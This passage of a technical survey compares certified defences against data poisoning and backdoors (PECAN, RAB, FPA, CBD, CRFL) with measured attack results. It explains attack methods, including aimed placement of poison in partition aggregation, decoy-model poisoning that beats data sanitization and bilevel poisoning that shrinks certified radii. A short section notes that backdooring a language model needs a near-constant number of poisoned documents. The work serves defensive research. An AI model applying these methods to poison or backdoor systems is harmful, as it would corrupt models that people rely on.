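The solver produces an attack and a proven limit on the damage, called the dual bound, and either can improve without the other. In a test on 80 iris flowers, of which the attacker could replace eight with arbitrary data, tighter limits on intermediate values made the dual bound improve faster but hardly affected the attacks. A separate search found better attacks by repeatedly retraining the model with slightly different sets of poisoned examples.

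On Halfmoons, with 100 training points and 40 test points, the solver had one hour for each budget. It proved the exact worst case for up to five flipped labels. From six flips on, it still produced a valid certificate, but a gap remained between the certificate and the best attack. There are about 75 million ways to flip five of 100 labels and 1.2 billion ways to flip six. For label flips, retraining the model for every possible choice can also find the exact worst case for up to about four flips, so the solver went only slightly further than brute force.

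The earlier methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified 0% on these problems, so the whole gap between their bounds and the exact worst-case accuracy for up to five flips on Halfmoons came from loose proofs. This result probably exaggerates how weak the earlier methods are on larger datasets. Sosnin and colleagues attribute the zeros to the small number of training examples, which gives each poisoned one a large influence.

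The exact worst case also applies to only one training run, with fixed starting values and a fixed order of the examples. If the defender shuffles the data differently, the worst attack and the damage it does may change. By contrast, RAB's certificate covers the result of a vote over many noisy training sets.

To include backdoors, the solver would also have to optimize the changes to the test images. Applying the same changes to every image would represent a fixed trigger, while allowing different changes for each would represent an attacker who adapts the trigger to the image. The difference between the two results would show how much a certificate loses by checking every image against its own worst trigger. Sosnin and colleagues did not run this experiment, so we don't know how loose a backdoor certificate is, even for their single-layer models.

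## How much of the gap comes from weak attacks

Many experiments measure accuracy with a trigger designed for an undefended model, which gives only a loose upper bound on worst-case accuracy. The attacker chooses the poisoned images without considering how the defended model trains or votes, and may use only a fraction of what the threat model permits. For example, partition aggregation's certificate covers inserted images with any content and any label. An attacker who inserts 60 ordinary digits with one bright pixel each may reach the permitted number of images but barely uses the freedom to choose their content and labels.

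For a few simpler defences, researchers have replaced an existing attack with one designed to beat that defence, keeping the budget the same. In one case, the model's error rate more than doubled. That case involved ordinary poisoning without triggers, so it shows how far an existing attack can fall short of a tailored one, but it does not measure the shortfall for certified backdoor defences.

### Poison tuned to the wrong training procedure

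Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, tested what happens when the defender uses a different training method from the one the attacker expected. They altered training images so that an ordinarily trained model would misclassify images from one target class. They trained other models on the same poisoned images, using three methods that prepare a model for randomized smoothing. The table gives accuracy on the target class for CIFAR-10.

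| Training method | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.71% | 0.36% |
| Noise added to the training images | 88.84% | 88.38% |
| Noise plus training on evasion attacks | 79.48% | 74.95% |
| Training that directly enlarges the certified radius | 87.12% | 88.54% |

The poison destroyed the undefended model's accuracy on one class but had little effect on the models trained with noise. The attacker hadn't designed the poison to work against noisy training, so this result doesn't show that noisy training stops poisoning.

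### Poison that reaches the wrong models

In partition aggregation, an attack can also fail because of which models receive the poisoned images. Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "7" over "1", so an attacker has to switch 20 votes. A poisoned image helps only if it reaches one of the 70 models that vote "7" and the attacker has not already switched that model.

An attacker who copies some sevens, adds a trigger and relabels them leaves to chance which part of the training set each copy goes to. But the partition rule depends only on the image, so an attacker who knows the rule can calculate where each copy will go. If a copy would go to the wrong part, the attacker can change a pixel slightly and calculate again. With 100 equally likely parts, this takes about 100 tries per image and no training.

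The table compares the two strategies for three vote counts, with ties going to "1". The last two columns are for models that switch only after receiving five poisoned images, instead of the one the proof allows for. The figures for random placement are averages or close estimates.

| Votes for "7" and "1" | One image per model, aimed | One image per model, random | Five images per model, aimed | Five images per model, random |
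|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 to 43 | 7 | 13 | 35 | about 260 |
| 70 to 30 | 20 | 33 | 100 | about 355 |
| 90 to 10 | 40 | 58 | 200 | about 440 |

Random placement wastes far more of the budget when it takes several poisoned images to corrupt each model. If 100 poisoned images are spread at random over 100 parts, usually no part receives five. The defended model would still classify the test image as a "7", and the experimenters would record a success for the defence, although 100 well-placed images would have changed the prediction.

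The attacker also has to choose which predictions to attack. With 20 poisoned images, the attacker cannot overturn the 90 to 10 vote, but switching seven votes is enough to overturn the 57 to 43 vote. The best targets are models that belong to the majority in many close votes. An attacker who takes over ten models at random would overturn a given 57 to 43 vote only about 30% of the time. To find the close votes, the attacker can train a copy of the defended system and test it on images with the trigger added.

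The direction of the attack matters in a similar way for randomized smoothing, which has no parts to target. Weber and colleagues' proof allows for a shift in the direction to which the vote is most sensitive, and a bright pixel in the middle of the image is unlikely to cause a shift in that direction.

### A limit on the damage and an attack to match it

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) computed an upper limit on poisoning damage, together with an attack meant to reach it. The paper studied two-class linear models and attacks without triggers. The defender deletes training points too far from the centre of their class and trains on the rest, so the attacker has to add points that won't be deleted.

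Their algorithm measures damage by the model's loss, a penalty for points that the model classifies wrongly or only narrowly correctly. It repeats three steps:

1. Find the permitted point on which the current model has the highest loss, and add it to the attack.
2. Compute an upper limit on the damage from the current model, and keep the lowest limit found so far.
3. Adjust the model to fit the clean data and the new point better.

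If q is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones, the limit is

limit = loss on clean data + q × loss on the worst permitted point

The limit holds for any model used to compute it. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss cannot exceed the current model's on the same data. The current model's loss is highest when every attack point is the worst one permitted. For this kind of loss, the gap between the attack and the limit shrinks as the number of points grows.

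On two image datasets, one of MNIST ones and sevens and the other of dogs and fish, the attack raised the loss almost to the certified limit. The gap was wider for error rates. Even with q = 0.3, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised test error above 4%, while the certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals. Since the attack nearly reached the limit on loss, the remaining gap probably comes mostly from using loss to bound errors, because points classified correctly by a narrow margin add to the loss without being errors.

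These certificates are approximate. They assume that the test data resemble the training data and that deleting outliers removes little useful data. They also assume that the defender knows the true class centres. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, an attack with q = 0.3 raised the error on the digits to 40%. The poison shifted a class centre, which changed the rule for deleting points.

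On two text datasets, the attack did far less damage than the limit allowed. The limit was looser because it ignored the requirement that word counts be whole numbers. The attack had to meet this requirement and relied on approximate solutions, which weakened it. Even so, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error on IMDB reviews from 12% to 23%.

#### What a better attack found

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five rules for deleting suspicious training points, one at a time, again adding 3% poisoned data. One rule trains a first model on all the data and deletes the points it fits badly. Against this rule, a slightly improved version of the 2017 attack raised the error on the Enron emails from 3% to only 10.0%. A new version raised it to at least 23.7% against each of the five rules. At least 13.7 percentage points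 of the accuracy measured under the older attack were therefore due to that attack's weakness.

The older attack maximised the loss on all the training data, including the poisoned points. The model could fit the real emails well and the poison badly, so it made few errors on new emails, and the poisoned points were easy to find and delete. An attack can therefore come close to the limit on loss and still be far from the worst case for accuracy. To keep the model from fitting the poison badly, Koh and colleagues first built a decoy model that fits the training data reasonably well but does badly on the test data. They then used only poisoned points that fit the decoy, which pulls the trained model towards it and makes the poison look normal.

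Two other new attacks reached errors of 18.3% and 22.5% on Enron. The one that reached 22.5% used the same decoy models as the strongest attack, so the similar results are only weak evidence that 24% is close to the worst case. An exact search like Sosnin and colleagues' could determine whether it is, but such a search works only for much smaller problems. The new attack that Koh and colleagues tried on the ones and sevens, where the 2017 certificate allowed little damage, had no appreciable effect.

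They also changed the defender's settings after preparing the poison. One setting was the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. When the defender used a tenth of the strength the attacker expected, the error caused by the weakest of the three attacks fell from at least 18% to below 10%. The strongest attack still caused an error of 22% against the same deletion rule. Even an attack designed for a particular defence can therefore do much less damage than is possible if it depends on details that the attacker gets wrong.

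### Attacks that lower the certificate

After their first poison failed against noisy training, Mehra and colleagues designed a second, bilevel attack against such training, in which one optimization problem contains another. The inner problem trains a model with noise on the poisoned data, and the outer problem adjusts the poisoned images to shrink that model's certified radius. The researchers replaced the count of votes, which changes in jumps, with an average of the model's class probabilities, so that the attacker could tell which small changes help. The altered images kept their correct labels, and the changes were too faint to see.

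The attack reduced the target class's average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero, by more than 30%. The certificate covers evasion attacks, so the result does not measure how many triggered images a backdoor defence would classify correctly. It does show that training with noise was vulnerable to poisoned data designed to exploit it.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) describes a backdoor that makes certification fail whenever the trigger is present. The attack targets deployed models that give an answer only if they can prove that no small change to the input would alter the answer. Otherwise the model abstains, and the system falls back on something slower or less accurate, such as a human operator. With 1% poisoned data, the share of certified predictions fell by up to 95 percentage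 points. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing backdoor defences to the new attack, but these had little or no effect.

The certificates the model still issued were valid, so the attack did not break the proof. It made the model less available, which can happen even if the underlying predictions stay correct. In that case, certified accuracy on triggered inputs falls while the accuracy of the underlying predictions does not, so the gap grows. Backdoor defences that abstain when they cannot certify a prediction, as RAB's published procedure does, may be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

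### Audits of differential privacy

The closest parallel to comparing backdoor certificates with attacks comes from privacy research. A proof of differential privacy gives an upper limit on ε, which measures how much one training example can change the outcome of training. An audit uses an attack to find a lower limit on ε, by showing that someone can tell whether the training data contained a particular example.

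Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, used poisoning for this purpose. They trained 500 models on the original data and 500 on a version with k poisoned examples, then tested each model for signs of the poison. Ignoring δ, the small allowance for failure, the lower limit is

ε ≥ ln(share flagged with poison / share flagged without poison) / k

If the test flags 40% of the models trained with one poisoned example and 20% of the others, ε must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The researchers then lower this figure to allow for chance.

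Jagielski and colleagues began with an ordinary backdoor, a white square in the corner of the image. On a dataset of clothing pictures, the highest lower limit on ε it established was 0.11, even when they switched off the noise that provides the privacy, which left ε with no proven upper limit. DP-SGD, the training method, shrinks the large changes to the model that an ordinary backdoor relies on. So they designed a poisoned example that pushes the model in the direction in which the real data vary least. Even a small push stands out in that direction, so the attack still works after the shrinking. On the clothing pictures, its lower limit was on average 3.84 times that of the ordinary backdoor.

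Some of the remaining gap came from the proof. Training usually starts from random parameter values, but the proof has to hold for any fixed starting values, so it doesn't count any protection the randomness adds. With a proved ε of 4, the best attack on the clothing pictures demonstrated an ε of 0.89 when every run started from the same values, but at most 0.18 when the starting values varied widely. All these models had a training accuracy of 96% to 98%.

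#### Giving the attacker the powers that the proof assumes

Nasr, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Adversary Instantiation*, asked whether the rest of the distance came from a pessimistic proof or a weak attack. They tried six attackers, each with more power than the one before:

1. The attacker adds an ordinary example and sees only the outputs of the final model.
2. The attacker designs the added example to disturb training.
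3. The attacker also sees the model at every stage of training.
4. The attacker can also replace the added example as training proceeds.
5. The attacker directly chooses how the added example changes the model, within the permitted length.
6. The attacker also chooses the rest of the training data.

The table shows how the gap between measured attack resistance and the certified lower bound changed across the two studies. The studies used different datasets, so only large differences between rows matter.

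| Attack | Data | Proved ε | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary example, tested by Jagielski and colleagues | Shopping records | 4 | 0.04 |
| Poison in the direction of least variation | Shopping records | 4 | 0.46 |
| The same poison with fixed starting values | Clothing pictures | 8 | 1.90 |
| Ordinary example, tested by Nasr and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Attacker with all six powers | MNIST | 2 | About 2 |

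When the attacker had every power that the proof allows, the attack matched the proved ε, so no better analysis can lower that ε without further assumptions about the attacker or the data. For weaker attackers, the gap remained large. Letting the attacker see the model at every stage made surprisingly little difference. *A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2022) later compared the poisoned examples from the two studies and found that they worked about equally well against DP-SGD. This suggests that the attack closed the gap mainly because of the attacker's added powers rather than a cleverer poisoned example.

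Later auditing methods need far fewer training runs. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) describes one that needs only two runs and gives precise estimates on ordinary datasets that no attacker has designed, and another that needs a single run. The paper also reports that models with the same proved guarantee can leak very different amounts of information, depending on their training settings, which complicates any use of ε to forecast leakage.

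### How far the parallel holds for backdoors

A similar series of attackers would make sense for partition aggregation. The strongest attacker controls the vote of every model that the poison reaches. This matches the certificate for a single test image by construction, since changing 20 votes overturns a lead of 70 to 30. A weaker attacker has to insert real training images but can choose where to place them, and a still weaker one has to place them at random. How much the damage falls at each step would show which of the proof's assumptions accounts for most of the gap. Audits can also expose errors. A measured ε above the proved one means that the proof or the program is wrong, just as a successful attack within the budget would refute a certificate computed from clean data.

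Nasr and colleagues' result does not show that a backdoor certificate is exact for ordinary data, even if the certificate comes from the same privacy analysis. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every possible dataset, so they could let their strongest attacker design the dataset. A backdoor certificate applies to a particular training set and test image, and its attacker can change only a few examples.

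A privacy attack also has an easier goal, because it can come close to the privacy limit without changing the result of a vote among trained models. Suppose one poisoned example raises the share of models that classify a test image as a "1" from 10% to 25%, while the other 75% still classify it as a "7". Ignoring sampling error, an auditor would infer that ε is at least ln 2.5, or 0.92. But the models would still vote for "7", so the defence's accuracy would not change.

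With 500 trials and 99% confidence, even a perfect privacy attack cannot show an ε above 4.54, because that many trials leave the attack's true error rates uncertain. Measured accuracy has no comparable ceiling, since one defended system can classify thousands of triggered images. But for a method like RAB, a single measurement requires training up to 1,000 models, so searching for the best poison by trial and error takes a lot of computation.

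### Adaptive attacks on certified backdoor defences

Qiao and colleagues' adaptive attack on Cert-SSBD did not search directly for the poison that changes the most votes, and it seems to have been weaker than their ordinary attack.

The broader survey by Abad and colleagues counts defences with and without certificates together. Researchers considered an adaptive attacker for about 67% of the defences published at security conferences, compared with about 55% at AI conferences. Abad and colleagues warn that considering such an attacker does not by itself show that a defence works. The newest of the five most used attacks dated from 2021. One theoretical framework against poisoning had been tested only against a change in the kind of data, not against any attack.

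## What certificates predict about attacks used in practice

Most attacks a defender meets will not be the worst possible. A certificate could still help with them if defences with higher certified accuracy also held up better against ordinary patches, noise patterns and poisoned files. Published tests partly support this idea. Defences whose certificates cover both the poisoned data and the trigger gave few wrong answers in actual attacks, while those whose certificates cover only one often gave many. But the defences with the fullest certificates also abstained most of the time, and very few experiments compare certified defences with each other.

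### How PECAN certifies a full backdoor attack

The most informative tests come from Zhang and colleagues, whose method, PECAN, combines partition aggregation with a separate check on the trigger.

1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of n disjoint parts, and the defender trains one model on each part.
2. All n models vote on the test input, and the class with the most votes becomes the prediction.
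3. For each model, an existing proof method for evasion attacks tries to show that no permitted trigger can change its answer. If the proof fails, the model counts as abstaining.
4. The defender counts the proven votes for the winner (N1), the proven votes for the runner-up (N2) and the abstentions (N3).

The certified radius is

r = ⌊(N1 − N2 − N3 − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the winner would lose a tie and 0 otherwise. The formula assumes every abstaining model votes for the runner-up. It divides by two because one changed training example can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. In the earlier example with 100 models, 60 proven votes for "7", 25 for "1" and 15 abstentions give (60 − 25 − 15 − 1) / 2 = 9.5, so the radius is 9. A radius of zero means the prediction survives any permitted trigger, but one poisoned example might change it.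 If the number inside the brackets is negative, there is no certificate.

The attackers overwrote 20, 120 and 600 training examples in experiments with 100, 600 and 3,000 models, respectively. Each overwrite counts as two changes, so covering these attacks requires radii of 40, 240 and 1,200. In all three cases, about 90% of the models have to vote for the winner and pass the check. PECAN as a whole abstains on any input where fewer do.

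### Patches on images

For the image tests, Zhang and colleagues used BadNets patches and poisoned 0.2% of the training data without changing any labels. On CIFAR10-02, a two-class subset of CIFAR-10, the attacker put an eight-by-eight-pixel patch on images of one class to make the model predict the other. On MNIST, the attacker used nine different four-by-four-pixel patches in various places to make the model classify the digits 1 to 9 as 0.

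PECAN was compared with four other defences. Friendly Noise has no certificate. The certificate for Levine and Feizi's partition aggregation covers only poisoned data, and the one for PatchGuard++ covers only patches on the test image. Feature partition aggregation (FPA) covers both poisoned data and triggers, but only for small triggers in fixed positions. The last column of the table, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of wrong answers among the images on which the defence did not abstain.

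| Data | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy | Abstention | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-02 | None | 95.54% | 4.46% | – | 96% |
| CIFAR10-02 | Friendly Noise | 16.74% | 83.26% | – | 17% |
| CIFAR10-02 | PatchGuard++ | 1.64% | 0.30% | 98.07% | 85% |
| CIFAR10-02 | Partition aggregation | 6.21% | 24.60% | 69.19% | 20% |
| CIFAR10-02 | FPA | 0% | 0% | 100% | no answers |
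| CIFAR10-02 | PECAN | 0.87% | 22.86% | 77.27% | 4% |
| MNIST | None | 84.93% | 15.07% | – | 85% |
| MNIST | Friendly Noise | 11.41% | 88.59% | – | 11% |
| MNIST | PatchGuard++ | 0.76% | 4.77% | 94.47% | 14% |
| MNIST | Partition aggregation | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | FPA | 0% | 0% | 100% | no answers |
| MNIST | PECAN | 0.46% | 80.93% | 18.61% | 0.6% |

On CIFAR10-02, PECAN cut attack success from 95.54% to 0.87%. It made predictions on fewer than a quarter of the triggered images, but those predictions were nearly always correct. (Its three rates add up to 101%, so at least one must be wrong.) PatchGuard++ also had a low attack success rate, but it abstained on 98% of the images and misclassified most of the rest. FPA abstained on every image, so its attack success rate of zero is no evidence of robustness.

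Friendly Noise classified 83% of the triggered images correctly, but without any certificate. Its users would not know which 17% were wrong, whereas PECAN's users can see when it abstains. A fair comparison would require PECAN's accuracy when it cannot abstain, which Zhang and colleagues reported only for malware.

The MNIST result provides little evidence about PECAN's certificate. PECAN used PatchGuard++ for the trigger check on images, with a threshold that controls how readily a model abstains. For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between accuracy and attack success. On MNIST this was 1, which switches the check off and leaves plain partition aggregation, so the two rows are identical. Partition aggregation has no guarantee against triggers, yet it classified 81% of the triggered digits correctly. On CIFAR10-02 the best threshold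 was 0.99. A real defender could not choose the threshold this way, because attack success is unknown until the attack has happened.

### Three features in a malware file

The malware test used EMBER, which has 600,000 training programs, each described by 2,351 features such as the number of sections in the file. The attack, called XBA, finds the features that most affect a model's decisions and sets them to chosen values in some harmless programs. The model learns to treat these values as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then gives malware the same values. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the training programs and let the attacker change three features. For its trigger check on malware, PECAN used CROWN-IBP, an evasion defence that Zhang and colleagues also tested alone.

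| Defence | What the certificate covers | Attack success | Accuracy | Abstention | Wrong share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.16% | 32.84% | – | 67% |
| Isolation Forest | – | 28.74% | 71.26% | – | 29% |
| Partition aggregation | Poisoned data | 33.91% | 41.89% | 24.20% | 45% |
| CROWN-IBP | Trigger | 6.64% | 28.87% | 64.49% | 19% |
| FPA | Both, for a fixed trigger | 0.72% | 34.28% | 65.00% | 2% |
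| PECAN | Both | 2.19% | 29.46% | 68.35% | 7% |
| PECAN, forced to answer | – | 25.47% | 74.53% | – | 25% |

The two defences that cover the whole attack made the fewest errors when they answered. Partition aggregation was wrong on almost half of its answers, although its certificate held. Each answer had a radius large enough to cover the 600 overwritten programs, so models trained on clean data would have given the same answer to the triggered program. The poison therefore did not cause these errors. Either the three altered features made clean models misclassify the program, as in an evasion attack, or the models would have misclassified it even without those changes.

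With forced answers, PECAN's attack success rate was slightly below the 28.74% of Isolation Forest, which deletes statistical outliers from the training data. The difference could easily be chance, because Isolation Forest's figure has a standard error of 8.7 points. The other four uncertified defences did worse, with attack success between 59% and 67%. The defences that filter the training data had trouble finding so little poison. Isolation Forest deleted 73,961 programs and caught 146 of the 600 poisoned ones, while another filter, MDR, deleted 647 and caught none.

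PECAN's abstentions also lowered its accuracy even when there was no attack. It was right on 42.4% of clean programs and abstained on 56.4%, while the undefended model was right on 98.4%.

#### A weaker certificate with a lower attack success rate

Zhang and colleagues repeated the malware test with triggers of one and two features. The last three columns again show each defence's error rate on the programs for which it gave an answer.

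| Features in the trigger | Success without defence | PECAN's attack success | PECAN's abstention | PECAN: wrong answers | Partition aggregation: wrong answers | CROWN-IBP: wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.75% | 3.82% | 46.74% | 7% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 44.26% | 3.38% | 61.34% | 9% | 59% | 18% |
| 3 | 67.16% | 2.19% | 68.35% | 7% | 45% | 19% |

Larger triggers are harder to certify against. As the trigger grew, the share of programs that PECAN classified correctly with a certificate fell from 49% to 29%. The attack's success rate against PECAN also fell, even though the attack became far more effective against an undefended model. This happened because PECAN abstained more often. Plotting certified accuracy against attack success for these three points would therefore wrongly suggest that weaker certificates mean better protection.

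### Splitting the features instead of the examples

FPA gives each model all the training examples but only some of their features. A trigger in three features can affect at most three models, both in the poisoned data and in the test input. This works for malware, where a small group of features still carries useful information, but a small group of pixels carries too little. Each model received only four pixels on CIFAR10-02, with 256 models, and 14 on MNIST, with 56 models, and its predictions were little better than guesses.

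FPA also depends on the trigger always using the same features. Zhang and colleagues extended the malware attack to three different triggers of three features each, so FPA had to allow for nine features instead of three. This required more models, each with fewer features, and FPA's accuracy fell from 34.28% to 13.07%, with 86.65% abstention. PECAN, whose certificate allows a different trigger for every input, had done worse than FPA against one fixed trigger but did better against three, with 36.74% accuracy and 61.75% abstention.

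A defender can use the same construction for text by sorting the words of each document into groups, training a classifier on each group and taking a majority vote. A trigger of three words then affects at most three groups, and these are the same groups in every document because the attacker always uses the same words. A trigger made of writing style or sentence structure could affect all the groups, and a limit on the number of trigger words would not cover it.

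### Certificates without a matching attack

Some comparisons show large differences between certificates but don't measure resistance to attacks. In one, *BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) compared its certificates with RAB's for triggers that change one pixel. BagFlip trains each model on a random sample of the data and randomly changes some feature values in both the training examples and the test input. On MNIST zeros and ones, with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, BagFlip certified 96.5% of test images and RAB certified none. On CIFAR10-02 with 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 34.6% and 0%. Ordinary accuracy was almost the same for both methods. If certificates predict resistance, BagFlip should have resisted an attack far better than RAB.

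Zhang and colleagues later left BagFlip out of their BadNets tests because its certified accuracy against such large patches is zero. This is a reasonable way to save computation, but testing a defence against an attack for which it has no certificate is especially useful for learning whether certified and measured resistance are correlated.

Which certificate covers more images can depend on the attacker's budget. On MNIST, PECAN with 3,000 models certified more images than BagFlip when the attacker modified up to 0.63% of the training data. Between 0.98% and 1.63%, BagFlip still certified some images and PECAN certified none. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the different threat models. PECAN also allows insertions and deletions, so it counts each modification twice.

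### A certified detector

Certificates can also guarantee that a defender will detect a backdoor. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) considers a defender who receives a finished model and has a small set of clean images but not the training data. The attacker may control the whole training procedure.

CBD takes one image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of it and records how often the model predicts each class. It then averages these shares over the images. In a clean model with ten classes, each class's average share is roughly a tenth. A faint trigger that works reliably enlarges the region in which the model predicts the attacker's class, so that class gets an unusually large share. For comparison, the defender trains up to 100 models with the same architecture on the clean images, and flags the suspect model if its largest share is higher than those of nearly all the comparison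 models.

Detection is certain if the trigger's strength Δ satisfies

Δ < σ × (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

Here σ is the noise level and s is the share that sets off the alarm. The value π measures how well the trigger survives noise. It is the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the model still assigns to the attacker's class. With σ = 1, s = 0.7 and π = 0.9, the formula guarantees detection of triggers up to a strength of about 0.76. Detection is easier to certify when the trigger is more reliable, which is the reverse of what happens with certificates for predictions.

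Xiang and colleagues first tried 50 attacks per dataset with random faint triggers. The figures are for the best settings.

| Data | Certified detection | Measured detection | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

CBD detected every attack that it had certified, as it should if the proof is correct. The dataset with the weakest certificate also had the lowest measured detection rate, but SVHN's lower certificate made no difference to detection.

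Three common triggers, with 20 backdoored models for each combination, gave a looser relation. Each cell shows certified and then measured detection.

| Trigger | GTSRB | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets square | 15%, 90% | 65%, 95% | 25%, 75% |
| Chessboard pattern | 85%, 95% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Blended pattern | 35%, 95% | 80%, 90% | 40%, 60% |

The correlation between the certified and measured rates across the nine cells is about 0.57. The chessboard had the highest certified and measured rates on every dataset, though its measured rate tied with the blended pattern's on one. The BadNets square always had the lowest certified rate, but CBD detected it more often than the blended pattern on SVHN and CIFAR-10. For the square on GTSRB, reducing the number of comparison models from 100 to 25 lowered the certified rate from 15% to 5%, while the measured rate rose from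 90% to 95%.

Uncertified detectors sometimes did better than CBD. K-Arm found all the backdoored models on GTSRB, though it detected an average of 83% over the nine cells, compared with 89% for CBD. These averages overstate CBD's advantage, because CBD raised false alarms on 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, while K-Arm's threshold was set to limit false alarms to 5%.

### Rewards and shared models

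The reinforcement-learning certificate by Liu and colleagues gives a lower bound on average reward instead of accuracy. They tested it in HalfCheetah, a simulation in which a program learns from 2,000 recorded attempts how to make a robot run, and attacked it by changing the rewards in some of these records. Without an attack, the defended program collected an average reward of 87.0.

| Attack | Records poisoned | Certified lower bound | Measured average | Lowest of 150 runs |
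|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 10% | 48.76 | 79.73 | 76.52 |
| Random rewards | 20% | 23.17 | 75.94 | 71.96 |
| Reversed rewards | 10% | 48.76 | 68.49 | 61.33 |
| Reversed rewards | 20% | 23.17 | 60.97 | 56.39 |

The bound depends only on the poisoning budget, so it is the same for both attacks. Doubling the budget lowered the bound by 25.6 points, but the measured average fell by only 3.8 points with random rewards and 7.5 with reversed rewards. The bound correctly predicted that more poison would do more damage, but it greatly overstated the increase for these attacks.

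All four measurements used the same noise level, so they cannot show whether a stronger certificate would have meant more resistance. Liu and colleagues compared their certificates with those of COPA, an earlier method. In the game Freeway, COPA could guarantee at least half of the performance with 0.008% of the records poisoned, while the new method could guarantee it with 7.17%, about 900 times as many. They did not attack COPA, so the comparison does not show how much of this improvement would carry over to resistance to actual attacks.

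Federated learning offers a test in which the certificate does vary. Many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model on their own data and send only their changes to the model to a central server. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies such a model against backdoors. In each round, the server combines the changes, shrinks the model's parameters if they exceed a size limit and adds noise. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the model and combines their predictions by vote. This requires training only one model, whereas RAB trains one for every vote. The certificate assumes that each malicious client attacks only once, all in the same round.

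*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) attacked CRFL at several noise levels. CRFL stopped the paper's attack once the noise was strong enough for the certified radius to cover the trigger in every round. Certified and measured resistance rose together, but only at a noise level that few users would accept because it greatly reduced the model's accuracy.

The radius seems less informative for comparing different federated defences. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports a radius and an accuracy for six of them. In one setting, the paper's own method had a radius of 4.62 and an accuracy of 73.4%, while RFA, a rival method, had the smallest radius, −0.46, and the highest accuracy, 73.9%. If these accuracies are for clean images, they show only that a defence can have a large radius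 without losing much accuracy, and they don't measure resistance to triggers.

### Attacks outside the certified set

A certificate does not predict the outcome of an attack that exceeds the certified budget. The defence may fail completely or resist as well as it does within the budget, and measurements show both.

RAB could not certify any images against Weber and colleagues' large four-by-four patch, but it still classified between 27% and 46% of the scored images correctly. Partition aggregation has no guarantee against triggers, so its certificate does not distinguish between patched digits, where 0.6% of its answers were wrong, and malware with three altered features, where 45% were wrong.

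WaNet warps each picture in a different way. CBD can neither certify nor detect this attack, because noise easily disrupts the trigger, but this also makes the attack easy to stop. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 models with WaNet backdoors on each of two datasets, added noise to 1,024 copies of every test image and took a majority vote of the predictions. Attack success dropped quickly, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. However, smoothing does not always work against WaNet. Qiao and colleagues' MNIST results suggest that Cert-SSBD resisted SIG's faint wave pattern but not WaNet, possibly because models trained on noisy images learn to recognise the warping despite the noise.

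Partition aggregation still offers a partial guarantee against semantic triggers, such as a pair of sunglasses, because its certificate holds whatever the poisoned images contain. If the certified radius for a photograph of someone in sunglasses is at least as large as the number of poisoned examples, models trained on clean data would have classified that photograph the same way. The defender can test whether clean models recognise people in sunglasses by measuring ordinary accuracy, without knowing anything about the attack.

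Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that backdooring a language model takes a near-constant number of poisoned documents, however large the training set is. If that number is 250, it is 0.025% of a million documents but only 0.000025% of a billion, so a budget stated as a percentage can't be compared with the attack unless the size of the training set is known. The certificates discussed here depend on the number of poisoned examples. Partition aggregation would need at least 500 separately trained models to withstand 250 insertions, even if all the models agreed. Training that many digit classifiers takes hours, but training that many large language models is infeasible. The vote also has to choose from a fixed list of classes, so it does not directly apply to a model that writes free text.

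### How far the rankings agree

Comparing the two rankings requires both figures for at least two certified defences under the same attack. PECAN and FPA come closest to meeting this requirement, with four experiments. PECAN gave more correct certified answers in three of them, counting the MNIST test in which its trigger check was off. FPA gave more in the fourth, the malware test with a fixed trigger. FPA had the lower attack success rate in all four, so the two rankings agree only once. Most of the disagreement comes from FPA's abstentions. Ranking the defences by their accuracy when forced to answer might give a different order, but Zhang and colleagues report that figure only for PECAN.

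A certificate is a poor guide to whether a defence will do better than an uncertified one. In Weber and colleagues' one-pixel test on MNIST, RAB did better than several uncertified defences but far worse than Neural Cleanse, which has no certificate. On malware, PECAN with forced answers did much better than four of its five rivals and about as well as Isolation Forest.

Within a single method, certified and measured figures more often rise and fall together. They tended to do so for RAB's neural networks and, less closely, for CBD, but not for support vector machines with RAB's certificates. Each comparison uses nine results from only three datasets.

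In the malware tests, the kind of attack a certificate covers predicted measured resistance better than the share of inputs certified. PECAN was wrong on 7% to 9% of its answers for all three trigger sizes, while the two defences that cover half of the attack were wrong on 18% to 59% of theirs. These results come from one dataset, one family of attacks and the research group that developed PECAN.

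## How to test a certificate against attacks

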